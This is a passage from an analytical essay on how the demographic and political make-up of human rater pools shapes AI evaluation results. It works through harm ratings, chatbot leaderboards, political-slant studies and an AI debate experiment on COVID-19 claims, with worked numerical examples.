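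They also compared ratings of differently worded versions of the same request in the *PluriHarms* data. Across three pairs of requests, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points on a 100-point scale. For two questions about finding security flaws in software, 22% differed by that much, but the averages were almost identical (48 and 49), so the individual changes cancelled out. For two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% differed by that much, and the average fell from 80 to 65. Unstable ratings may therefore leave an average unchanged, or a change in wording may shift many people's ratings in the same direction. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose, as a hypothesis to test, that stressful working conditions could also shift many raters' judgments together.

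Ghafouri and colleagues' most striking claim is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis they didn't use repeated ratings. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's scores varied within a theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of a person's scores within a theme / variance expected for a random set of that person's scores

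If a rater's scores for six privacy prompts have a variance of 400, and random sets of six of their scores have an average variance of 800, the ratio is 0.5. The researchers treated a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took the majority label, dividing the scores at 50. They did this with all the raters, with only those whose ratio was below the median, and with only those above it.

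A high ratio need not mean unstable opinions, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. One person may consider every request about drugs harmful, while another may object to a request for instructions on making a drug but not to a question about its side effects. The second person's scores vary more within the theme, even if that person would give the same scores next week. The filter could therefore remove people who make finer distinctions and keep people who condemn whole topics. That might partly explain why raters with higher ratios gave lower harm ratings on average (correlation of −0.65).

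The size of the effect is also uncertain. The researchers report that 17 labels changed when they used only the more consistent raters and 11 changed when they used only the less consistent ones. The total of 28 would be 18.6% of labels if the analysis covered about 150 prompts. In that case, removing only the less consistent raters would have changed about 11% of labels. Removing half the raters at random would also change some labels, and the number changed that way would be a useful comparison.

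In the study by Ghafouri and colleagues, the average ratings of the more and less consistent raters differ by 13 points. They similarly describe this difference as the filter's effect on average ratings, but if the two groups are equally large, removing one changes the overall average by only about half as much.

Even so, the objection matters for participant skew, because a single round of ratings can't separate inconsistency from disagreement. If half the ratings of a reply are "harmful", the raters may be firmly split, or they may have no view and be answering at random. If the same people rated the reply again, firmly split raters would repeat their answers, while about half of those answering at random would change theirs. Changing the mix of participants could permanently change the label if raters hold firm views, but would just produce another random split if they don't.

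Random answers can also make groups with the same opinions look different. Suppose that in each of two groups, 90% of people with a settled view consider a reply harmful. If 20% of the first group and 40% of the second answer at random, 82% of the first group's ratings will be "harmful" but only 74% of the second's. A researcher might attribute the 8-point gap to different values. When both groups answer at random equally often, this hides part of any real difference between them. For example, if a quarter of each group answers at random, a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 15.

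Matching the pool to the population's demographics wouldn't solve this problem. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, education, politics and psychological traits hardly predicted the inconsistency ratio. The prompts' theme accounted for over four times as much of the variation in the ratio as differences between raters did, so removing raters may be less useful than identifying the topics that produce unstable answers.

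Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and estimate that a reliable measure of one person's consistency needs 15–20 repeats. Repeating 5–8% of items produces that many repeats only if each person rates roughly 200 items or more. At that rate, a POPQUORN rater who saw 50 comments would have had three or four repeats, enough to estimate the consistency of the whole pool but not to decide whom to exclude.

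Repeated ratings also can't show whether people understood the question in the same way. One person may take "harmful" to mean "likely to cause injury" and another may take it to mean "insulting to a group". Each could rate consistently, and their disagreement would look like a difference in values even if they would agree when asked each question separately.

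## Ratings of helpfulness and political slant

When people rate replies from 1 to 5, someone who habitually picks high numbers pushes up every score. Researchers studying chatbot helpfulness often avoid this by showing people two replies and asking which is better, since the habit can't affect that choice. But people may still want different things from a chatbot, so which reply they prefer can depend on who takes part.

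### How a leaderboard combines its raters

Researchers usually turn such choices into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each AI model i a strength, θ_i. The chance that someone prefers model i to model j is

P(i beats j) = e^θ_i / (e^θ_i + e^θ_j)

where e is about 2.718. Only the difference between the two strengths matters. Equally strong models each win half the time, a model with an advantage of 0.45 wins 61% of the time, and one with an advantage of 1 wins 73% of the time. Researchers choose the strengths that best fit all the recorded choices. They can therefore rank two models that nobody compared directly, as long as both faced some of the same opponents.

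The formula gives each model one strength, even if groups of people disagree about it. Suppose people under 35 prefer model A to model B, with a strength difference of 1 in A's favour, and older people prefer B by the same amount. Younger people are 80% of the sample but 40% of the target population. The pooled difference is roughly the average of the two groups' differences, weighted by their shares:

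sample: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

target population: 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.2

Model A wins about 64% of comparisons in the sample but would win 45% in the target population, so the sample ranks the wrong model first. Although 73% of each group agree on a favourite, the 45% win rate makes the population look nearly indifferent.

### Age and the choice of chatbot

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, looked for such disagreements in their HUMAINE project. They recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, covering 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation within each country. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed AI models at once, from a set of 28. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or called a tie on each of five dimensions: task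 performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the conversation flowed, trust and safety, and overall quality.

All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to study participants and supplied those for this project. The company benefits if its customers believe that careful recruitment changes results, and Prolific's *Product Updates* mentions HUMAINE while promoting the company's evaluation services. The researchers have released their data, so others can check the findings.

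Their analysis extends the Bradley-Terry model to allow for ties and for differences between groups:

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^(−η) + ν)

Here η is A's advantage over B for a particular participant. It combines the difference between the models' general strengths with adjustments for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. The symbol ν reflects how readily people declare ties on that dimension. The researchers then used a form of post-stratification, weighting the adjustments by each group's share in census data, to produce a single leaderboard.

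Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, made by the French company Mistral, would have topped a leaderboard based only on Americans aged 18–34, but it ranked fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second among the younger group and tenth among the older one.

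Some of this movement is probably chance. Each of the 22 groups made 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, so the average model appeared in only about 130 to 190 of them. A win rate from so few comparisons has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The analysis reduces this noise by pulling each group's results towards the average, but many of the lower-ranked models were so close that a small change could move one by several places. Still, the groups were similar in size, so chance can't easily explain why ranks moved about twice as much by age as by politics or ethnicity. According to Prolific, age was still the largest source of disagreement in a later round, when the newer Gemini 3 Pro led.

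Older and younger people may agree about what makes a good reply and still rank models differently. Participants chose their own topics, so younger people may have asked more about technology, for example, and older people more about health. A model that was better at technology would then rank higher among the young. The project's announcement, *HUMAINE* (2025), leaves the relationship between topics and demographics to future work. A company choosing a chatbot for older customers may not need to know the reason for the difference, but a developer deciding whose preferences to train a model on does, because better answers about health might satisfy both age groups.

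The announcement covers an earlier round with 27 models. It describes the size of the differences more cautiously, concluding that they weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the rankings.

A pool can have the right share of each age group and each party but the wrong combinations of the two, such as too many young conservatives. The analysis assumes that the adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics can be added together, in which case the combinations don't matter. Petrova and colleagues tested this assumption on how often people declared ties. The average departure from it was at most 2.4 percentage points for any pair of traits. The largest single departure was 8.5 points, for a combination of politics and ethnicity in the United Kingdom, where some combinations were very rare. For example, only 26 observations came from Black supporters of Reform UK.

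### Task performance, style and trust

If participants' backgrounds matter less on checkable tasks, rankings for task performance should vary less between groups than rankings for style or trust. The same HUMAINE participants judged all three, so the data could test this, but Petrova and colleagues don't report the groups' rank shifts separately for each dimension.

They do report some tie rates by age. On communication style, people of all ages declared a tie in 17–20% of comparisons. On task performance, the rate rose from 32% among the youngest participants to 39% among the oldest. Age therefore made more difference to tie rates on task performance, the dimension that sounds more checkable. However, a tie rate only shows how often people had a preference, so two groups with the same tie rate could favour opposite models.

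Ratings of task performance were also impressions, not checked against an answer key. Someone who asks two chatbots about a medical symptom may prefer the clearer explanation without knowing which one is right. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the participants' favourite, ranked only 13th on HELM, a set of technical tests. However, HELM uses different tasks and doesn't necessarily cover the same models. In a pilot study with 514 Americans, ratings of how effectively a model did its task and how well it reasoned were so closely related that the researchers couldn't separate them statistically. If a general impression of a model influences every rating, the task performance ratings will also partly reflect taste.

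To compare checkable and value-laden judgments properly, an experimenter could give everyone the same questions, some with known answers. They could then check whether groups differed more in how often they preferred the correct reply or in which style they liked.

The results for trust and safety are hard to use in any such comparison because participants declared a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% for overall quality. Participants expressed a preference on trust and safety in only about 8,400 of the study's roughly 24,000 comparisons, so those rankings would differ more between groups by chance than rankings of overall quality.

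The ties may mean that the models were equally safe, or that safety seldom came up. Most conversations were requests for information, and common subjects included health, sport, technology and cooking. Someone comparing two recipes has little reason to call one model more ethical. HUMAINE therefore provides little evidence about whether the groups would agree on replies to dangerous requests, like those in the previous section's harm ratings.

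### When the raters share a profession

*Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025) found much less difference by age. The researchers asked 678 people who work in advertising, marketing and strategy to compare short pieces of marketing work by 16 AI models, such as a campaign idea of under 50 words for a particular brand. The participants volunteered in response to invitations from industry organisations and made 11,012 comparisons in total. The ranking of the models did not change significantly with participants' age or gender.

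Preferences differed modestly by country. Australian and British participants tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, which ranked lower in the other two countries. But the models were all close in strength, ranging from −0.27 to 0.18, so the best would beat the worst only about 61% of the time. Bhat and colleagues warn that this closeness may make rankings within subgroups unstable.

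The two studies may conflict less than they seem to, because they report different things. HUMAINE's figure of 2.8 places is the average size of a shift in either direction, so chance alone would make it greater than zero. Bhat and colleagues report whether the order changed significantly. With models this close, ranks could differ by several places between age groups without any difference being significant.

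Their study could also have missed moderate differences. Each model appeared in about 1,380 comparisons. If participants were divided into two equal age groups, a model's win rate would have to differ between the groups by more than about 5 percentage points to be statistically significant. Most win rates were between 45% and 55%, so a smaller difference could still change much of the ranking. The real threshold is probably higher, because each person made about 16 comparisons and those aren't independent of one another.

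Real differences between age groups may also be smaller here. Marketing professionals learn similar ideas about what makes a good campaign, and those who ignore these ideas may not stay in the profession. The researchers also balanced the brands and types of request across participants, whereas HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics. If topics caused much of the age difference in HUMAINE, the difference should be smaller when everyone judges similar material. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which explanation is right. An experimenter could find out by giving marketing professionals and members of the public the same pairs of replies.

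An agency choosing a model for its staff can reasonably rely on professionals' ratings. But if it wants to know which campaign will appeal to customers, the target population is the customers, and agreement among professionals may only show that they share tastes.

Replacing human raters with an AI model doesn't solve the problem. Bhat and colleagues tried three AI judges, whose rankings of the models correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the professionals' rankings.

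### What people say they want

Two people can choose the same reply for different reasons, and their choices don't record those reasons. For example, both may prefer a reply that is friendly and accurate, one for its tone and the other for its accuracy, and then disagree when the friendlier reply is less accurate. How much a pool of participants appears to agree can therefore depend on which replies they compare.

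PRISM, the dataset in which one person scored the same greeting 10, 50 and 100, also contains 1,500 people's answers to an open question. It asked them to imagine instructing an AI model and to describe, in two to five sentences, how it should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted these answers by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

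The table shows how many people wanted or rejected four of the values. The last column leaves out those with mixed or unclear views.

| Value | Wanted it | Mixed or unclear | Rejected it | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 729 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Guardrails on what the AI will say | 106 | 18 | 38 | 74% |
| Behaving like a human | 131 | 22 | 76 | 63% |
| Influencing users or being biased | 12 | 5 | 265 | 4% |

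Opposition to AI that tries to influence its users was so one-sided that a moderately skewed pool would still show it. People disagreed more about human-like behaviour. Some wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while others found this creepy or worried that AI would replace human relationships. If the share in favour fell by 14 percentage points, the majority would reject it.

These shares describe only people who raised the subject. The 85% or so of participants who didn't mention human-like behaviour may be indifferent to it or may have written about something else. Similarly, the 51% who didn't mention truthfulness presumably still don't want a chatbot that lies. The counts also depend on who sorts the answers. When a second researcher independently sorted a tenth of them, the two agreed only moderately (0.49 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance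 would produce).

Even truthfulness meant different things to different people. Some wanted claims backed by expert consensus or reliable sources, while others wanted all sides presented so they could decide for themselves. A few wanted facts even if they were unpopular or broke with "political correctness". All of them might prefer the correct date of a battle to a wrong one but choose different replies about who was to blame for the war.

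Many people also wanted the model's behavior to depend on the situation. For example, they wanted a formal manner for professional work and a looser one for storytelling, or no abusive language unless the user had asked for it. If office workers and novelists rate a reply without knowing its purpose, each group may assume the setting it knows best. They could then disagree about the reply even if they agree on what suits an office and what suits a novel.

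PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, and its British and American samples match census data. But all the participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. In countries where few people speak English or do online tasks for pay, they may have little in common with the rest of the population, so including many countries doesn't make the pool representative of the world.

### Where Republicans and Democrats agree

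The largest experiment on political answers found considerable agreement among participants. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 AI models from eight companies. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that 10,007 Americans then made 180,126 assessments of the answers, comparing them in pairs without knowing which models had written them.

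*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the 30 questions as left-leaning. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker left slant in the models of seven. For OpenAI's o3, Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports a perceived lean towards the Democrats on 27 questions and no lean on the other three.

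One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from the Chinese company Alibaba generated an answer favoring abolition on the grounds that human life is always valuable. The answer didn't mention victims' families or whether the death penalty deters crime, and participants saw it as left-leaning. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports that they rated a Gemini answer to the same question as neutral and one from Amazon's Nova as fairly right-leaning.

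When all groups see a slant in the same direction, changing the mix of groups can change how strong the average slant looks but not its direction. Suppose that participants rate an answer from −1 (favours the Democrats) to +1 (favours the Republicans), and that Republicans give it −0.3 on average and Democrats −0.1. Any mix of the two will average between −0.3 and −0.1. If Democrats instead gave the answer +0.1, the average would lean right when less than a quarter of the pool was Republican and left when more than a quarter was.

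In a second round, which covered the major models available by late summer 2025, Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats or independents did. Democrats also saw a left slant in three of the five models that Hall describes, so any mix of Democrats and Republicans should find a left slant in those three. For the other two, the finding could depend on the pool's partisan balance.

The agreement may be partly due to the question, since a participant mainly has to know what the parties stand for to say which one an answer favours. A Democrat who wants to abolish the death penalty can recognise that abolition is more popular on the left and still think an answer supporting it is right. Rating slant is therefore only partly a value judgment, and partisans may agree on the more factual part while disagreeing about whether the slant is a fault.

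A measure of perceived bias can also make people who agree look divided. In the experiment on economic misconceptions described earlier, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, participants rated ChatGPT's bias on a scale from strongly right-wing to strongly left-wing. The researchers then counted how many people saw a bias against their own party. Among participants who hadn't read a claim that ChatGPT was biased, more Republicans than Democrats saw a bias against their own party. This gap could arise even if everyone agreed about the direction of the bias. If they all thought ChatGPT leaned left, every Republican would count as seeing such a bias and no Democrat would.

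That question was also about a famous product, and the researchers note that right-wing media had already covered "woke AI" heavily. Participants in the study by Westwood and colleagues saw answers without the models' names, so a company's reputation was less likely to influence them. Participants rated the models from Elon Musk's company xAI as the second most left-leaning, although Musk promotes them as unbiased.

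Republicans, Democrats and independents also all gave much higher quality scores to answers without a slant than to slanted ones. A researcher testing whether unslanted answers scored higher would therefore get the same result from any of the three groups. The average score of a slanted answer does depend on the pool, because Republicans rated Republican-slanted answers more highly than Democrats did, and Democrats did the same for Democratic-slanted ones.

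People might call an answer unslanted because they like it, which would produce the same pattern. But when the researchers instructed models to take a neutral stance, participants found the answers less biased and of higher quality. Participants' tastes can't explain this difference as easily, because the researchers decided which answers were meant to be neutral. The instruction reduced perceived slant most among Republicans, so a pool with too many of them would overstate how much it helps.

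All the participants were Americans, and "left" and "right" depend on a country's politics. An answer favouring universal public health insurance might seem left-leaning in Texas but unremarkable in Norway. Because American partisans agreed in their ratings, the results support conclusions about how Americans see these models, but a developer who used those ratings to make a chatbot neutral worldwide would be relying on a very skewed pool.

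The models have also changed since 2025. The Decoder describes a Washington Post investigation of six newer models, which found that most still took left-leaning positions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases. The investigation doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats would still agree about their answers.

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose questions without a clear right answer, such as those on the death penalty and school vouchers. A neutral answer to such questions can present both sides without misleading anyone. Hall told Harrison that people may see a correct answer as slanted and an incorrect one as neutral. He and his colleagues plan to test questions with clear facts, where he thinks a chatbot may seem biased for simply stating them.

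## Factual claims that people dispute along political lines

Some factual questions have an answer that people on one political side are reluctant to accept. Whether cloth masks filter air as well as surgical masks doesn't depend on anyone's values, but feelings about mask rules may influence which answer people believe. An experimenter can still count mistakes, as in a reading test. The pool's political make-up matters if people with different beliefs make different mistakes, or if some respond to evidence that others resist.

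### Judging claims about COVID-19

Salman Rahman and colleagues compared debate with consultancy on such questions in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Their 68 judges assessed claims from a set of 121 about COVID-19, including that infected people without symptoms may carry as much virus as those with symptoms, and that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps hospital patients.

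The answer key came from *Check-COVID*, a dataset that Wang, Harwood and colleagues (2023) built from news articles that cite scientific papers. Graduate students read a paragraph from an outlet such as the BBC and the abstract of a paper it cited. They chose or wrote a claim, then wrote a version that reversed it. For example, a claim that cloth masks protect much less than medical masks became a claim that the two protect equally well. The students marked each claim as supported or refuted by the abstract, and the researchers proofread the results.

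Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to select claims that non-experts would find plausible whether true or false, and where people's existing beliefs might affect their first judgment. They then narrowed the selection by hand.

Each judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence rating from 0 to 100. Three rounds of debate or consultancy followed. Copies of GPT-4o served as the advisers, and the consultant's side was chosen at random. Judges could ask questions but couldn't read the sources the advisers cited, which included reliable and unreliable web pages. They then gave a final answer and confidence rating.

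The researchers surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific and chose 34 judges with mainstream beliefs and 34 with sceptical ones. Sceptical judges believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. This selection leaves out people with mixed views, such as someone who trusts vaccines but thinks the virus was man-made.

### What changed with belief

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after each protocol.

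| Protocol | Judges' beliefs | Sessions | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Mainstream | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% | +6.9 |
| Debate | Sceptical | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% | +7.0 |
| Consultancy | Mainstream | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% | −7.5 |
| Consultancy | Sceptical | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% | +5.0 |

Belief made little difference to the judges' first answers. Across both protocols, mainstream judges started at about 64% and sceptical judges at about 61%. Many of the claims, such as that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure to the virus, have no obvious political side. Mainstream beliefs can also mislead, since someone who supports mask-wearing may overrate cloth masks.

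Debate improved on the judges' own first answers by almost the same amount among mainstream and sceptical judges. Rahman and colleagues emphasise final accuracy instead, and conclude that mainstream judges benefited most from debate. Final accuracy was 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy among mainstream judges, and 4.7 points higher among sceptical judges, which was not statistically significant. Most of the gap between these two figures arises because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptical judges more accurate.

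How much the pool's make-up matters therefore depends on what debate is compared with. By the bias formula for effects, debate's advantage over consultancy would be 0.8 × 15.2 + 0.2 × 4.7 = 13.1 points in a pool that was 80% mainstream, and 6.8 points in a pool that was 20% mainstream. Debate's gain over first answers would be about 7 points in either pool. A developer would need to know the mix of beliefs among its future judges when choosing between debate and a single adviser, but might not when choosing between debate and no help.

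Neither pattern is certain. If the sessions were independent, the true gains from debate could still differ between the groups by about 9 points in either direction. The gap between 15.2 and 4.7 could also be due to chance. Of the sceptical judges' 4.7-point advantage, 2.7 points were already present in their first answers, which were more accurate in the debate sessions than in the consultancy sessions.

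Judges' confidence changed in the same way as their accuracy. The researchers scored each change as positive if it moved a judge towards the truth. Debate produced average changes of +15.3 among mainstream judges and +14.6 among sceptical ones, while consultancy produced −12.6 and +6.9 respectively.

Consultancy may have had such different effects in the study because mainstream judges ended up agreeing with the consultant more often, in 78% of sessions compared with 67% for sceptical judges. When the consultant argued for the right answer, mainstream judges were right 86% of the time and sceptical judges 82%. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges were right 29% of the time and sceptical judges 47%. Sceptical judges may distrust confident experts in general, or they may have been more careful. Either way, their resistance helped them because the consultant was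 wrong about half the time.

Debate would help judges less if the consultant were more reliable. Suppose the consultant were right 75% of the time and judges responded to right and wrong arguments as they did in the experiment. With consultancy, mainstream judges would then score 0.75 × 86 + 0.25 × 29 ≈ 72%, about the same as with debate, and sceptical judges would score about 73%, about 4 points higher than with debate. Debate's advantage, and how much it varies with belief, may therefore depend on how often the consultant is wrong. A deployed AI model will rarely be wrong half the time on ordinary questions, though it might be on the hardest ones.

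The version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* for the NeurIPS machine-learning conference adds claims about climate change. Debate beat consultancy by 4–10 percentage points across the COVID-19 and climate claims. The overall advantage on COVID-19 claims was 10 points, so it was apparently smaller on climate claims.

### Different judges in the two halves

All 68 judges took part in the consultancy sessions, but according to the appendix, only 51 of them went on to the debates. The researchers report averages of 6.6 consultancies and 8.8 debates per judge, which matches 448 sessions of each kind divided among 68 and 51 judges.

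The researchers chose the 51 judges for thoughtful engagement and well-expressed reasoning. Such people may be better at judging arguments, so debate could look more accurate partly because the weaker judges had left. The remaining judges had also practised on consultancy, which always came before debate.

We can estimate how much the selection might matter. If every judge had the same number of consultancy sessions and the 17 who left scored 50%, the other 51 must have scored about 63% to produce the overall average of 60%. Debate's overall advantage among those 51 would then be about 7 points instead of 10. The advantage would disappear if the departing judges had scored only about 30%, which seems unlikely.

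The result for sceptical judges is more fragile. If a quarter of them left, and those who left had scored 50% with consultancy, the rest would have scored 69% with consultancy, the same as with debate. Selection could then explain debate's whole 4.7-point advantage. For selection to explain the whole advantage among mainstream judges, the quarter who left would need to have scored about 10%.

This calculation doesn't account for practice. Judges learn what to ask and how an AI adviser evades a question, and that experience could help them in the debates. The first answers can't show this effect, because judges gave them before hearing any arguments. An experimenter could address both problems by having every judge use both protocols in random order.

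### Political stance and simulated judges

The researchers used regressions to check whether belief predicted accuracy after controlling for other traits. The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds of a correct answer among mainstream judges by the odds among sceptical judges. A ratio of 1 would mean that belief made no difference. The ratio was 0.70 for consultancy (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 1.10) and 1.10 for debate (0.71 to 1.71). Neither ratio differs significantly from 1.

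In a third regression, the estimated ratio was 1.55 times as high with debate as with consultancy, but the interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74. The data are therefore compatible with debate's advantage differing greatly between the groups, or not at all.

Only the consultancy regression controls for political stance. The debate regression instead controls for whether judges lived in an urban, suburban or rural area, so the study doesn't test whether debate helps liberals and conservatives equally. Its two groups differ in their beliefs about a virus. Such beliefs are related to politics in the United States, but many conservatives accept vaccines and some liberals don't.

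Rahman and colleagues also gave GPT-4o the human judges' traits and beliefs and told it to judge the claims as those people would. Simulated judges could cheaply represent groups that a participant pool lacks. With debate, the simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the judges' traits and 77.3% when they didn't, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. GPT-4o without an assigned identity scored 69.8%.

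The simulated judges' higher scores are encouraging if the aim is to find an accurate judge, but a faithful simulation would have been right about as often as the human judges. In debates, the simulated judges gave the same verdict as the people they represented 66% of the time. Two unrelated judges with accuracies of 70% and 78% would agree on about 61% of claims, because both are usually right. The model agreed with the human judges slightly more often (68%) when it had no assigned identity.

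Assigned identities raised agreement in consultancy from 52% to 65%, but the debate results give little reason to trust a simulated sceptic as a substitute for a real one. GPT-4o's training data may also have included the facts about COVID-19, in which case its accuracy doesn't show how a person without that knowledge would use the debate.

### Politically balanced crowds

When people's political beliefs push their errors in opposite directions, an experimenter can try to cancel the errors by averaging people's answers. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 207 news articles that Facebook's software had flagged for possible fact-checking. In the study, 1,128 Americans on MTurk each rated the accuracy of 20 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Three professional fact-checkers researched and rated every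 article, and the experimenters compared these ratings with the average ratings from crowds with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans.

The fact-checkers' ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. The ratings of a crowd of eight people who could see which outlet had published the article had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average, and those of a crowd of 22 had a correlation of 0.66. Allen and colleagues conclude that small balanced crowds agree with fact-checkers about as well as fact-checkers agree with one another.

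This comparison slightly favors the crowds, because an average of three ratings is easier to correlate with than a single rating. If a fourth fact-checker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the other three, they would correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the three. The crowd of 22 falls a little short of this, though it does well for people who spent less than a minute on each article.

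Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, even on articles that weren't about politics. However, a crowd of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a balanced crowd of 26. In a large enough crowd, the errors of less accurate raters tend to cancel out. The main benefit of selecting more accurate raters was that roughly half as many were needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers.

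On a checkable task, a politically balanced crowd can be more accurate than a representative one. Suppose an article deserves an accuracy rating of 4 out of 7, and Democrats give it 4.6 on average and Republicans 3.4. A crowd with equal numbers of each gives the correct average of 4, while a representative sample of partisans in a city where 70% of them are Democrats gives 4.24. But the balanced crowd would give the wrong answer on a value-laden task meant to find out what the city thinks.

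Balancing the crowd works only if the two sides err in opposite directions by about the same amount. If Democrats rated the same article 4.6 and Republicans 4.2, the balanced crowd's average would still be 0.4 too high. Allen and colleagues also note that their method benefits from the roughly equal size of the two American parties. In a country with a large ethnic majority and a small minority, averaging could let the majority certify falsehoods about the minority.

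Allen and colleagues' MTurk sample wasn't nationally representative. About 66% of participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and 54% preferred the Democratic Party. Balancing the crowds by party corrects the partisan imbalance but not the difference in education, and the researchers acknowledge that a representative sample might do worse.

The researchers chose which articles each participant rated, and they caution that the results may not apply to systems where people choose for themselves, such as Twitter's Birdwatch (now Community Notes). In such systems, the pool can change from post to post. A platform with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans could still have mostly Republican raters on a post that attacks a Republican, and coordinated groups could all rate the same post.

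### Whether better reasoners are more partisan

Choosing more able judges may not reduce political errors. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2013) reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* that people who scored highest on numeracy were the most likely to interpret politically charged data in a biased way. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* explains that the opposite is usually expected because people who are poor with numbers may fall back on their existing beliefs when they can't interpret the data.

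For example, suppose crime fell in 200 of 300 cities that banned handguns in public, and in 100 of 125 cities that didn't. Crime fell in 67% of the cities with a ban and 80% of the others, so the figures suggest the ban doesn't work, but someone who only compares 200 with 100 will think it does. A numerate opponent of gun control may dislike that answer and work out the percentages, while a numerate supporter may accept it without checking. People who can't do the calculation will make the same mistake whatever their politics.

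If the effect is real, a skilled pool could be more sensitive to political skew than an unskilled one. Suppose numerate judges are right 80% of the time when the correct answer suits their politics and 50% when it doesn't, while less numerate judges are right 45% and 35% of the time. A numerate pool that is 70% liberal and 30% conservative would be right 71% of the time when the answer suits liberals and 59% when it suits conservatives, a gap of 12 points. A less numerate pool with the same political split would be right 42% and 38% of the time, a gap of 4 points.

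Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Cristina Ballarini and Steven Sloman found that people's politics influenced how they read data, but not that it influenced numerate people more. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues ran a modified version with 746 Western Europeans, using immigration instead of gun control. *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* lists their study among four that didn't find the effect. Another of the four is *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), whose researchers committed to a method in advance. A 2023 study designed to answer criticisms of the earlier replications didn't find the effect either.

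One of those criticisms, which Kahan makes in emails reproduced in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), is that Ballarini and Sloman's study differed from his in the number of participants and in how much they varied in numeracy and ideology. The objection is reasonable in principle, because a study with few highly numerate people or few committed partisans has little chance of detecting an effect that depends on both. But to defend the original finding, the objection would have to apply to several studies run in different places.

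The news-rating experiment also counts against it. Among both Democrats and Republicans, people who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking agreed more with the fact-checkers. This evidence is only indirect, because reflective thinking differs from numeracy and judging a headline differs from reading a table of figures. On balance, an experimenter has more reason to expect able judges to be accurate on political facts than to expect them to be more partisan.

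### When people dispute the answer key

All these results depend on the answer key being right, which many people would dispute. Allen and colleagues cite a poll in which 70% of Republicans and half of all Americans considered fact-checkers biased. A sceptical judge might object that the COVID-19 key relies on studies chosen by journalists at mainstream news outlets.

Disagreement alone doesn't make a question value-laden. People who dispute whether hydroxychloroquine cures COVID-19 disagree about what happens to patients who take it, and clinical trials can show which side is wrong, however many people reject the result.

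The answer key could still contain mistakes. A label in *Check-COVID* records what one abstract reported, and later research may have contradicted it. Wang and colleagues had every claim reviewed, but they don't report how often independent annotators agreed, because the annotators wrote many of the claims themselves.

Mistakes in the answer key that favour one side would distort comparisons between groups. Suppose the key is wrong on 5% of the claims, always in the direction of mainstream opinion, and that on those claims 80% of mainstream judges and 30% of sceptical judges choose the answer marked correct. That would raise the mainstream group's score by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 points relative to the sceptical group's, nearly as much as the gap between their first answers. The mistakes would distort the measured effect of debate less, because they affect a group's scores both before and after.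 But if debate persuaded a further 20% of judges to choose the true answer on those claims, a 1-point gain would appear as a 1-point loss.

A different problem arises when a claim's wording includes a value judgment. *Check-COVID* excludes opinions, but one of its claims is that COVID-19 "disproportionately affected" communities of color. The evidence is a study in which 29.2% of Hispanic participants and 8.1% of non-Hispanic white participants had been infected. Wang and colleagues explain that a fact-checking system has to compare the two percentages and decide that the difference is disproportionate. Few people would dispute the word with figures this far apart. If they were 9% and 8%, two readers could accept both figures and disagree about whether the difference was disproportionate, especially if one of them takes the word to imply unfairness.

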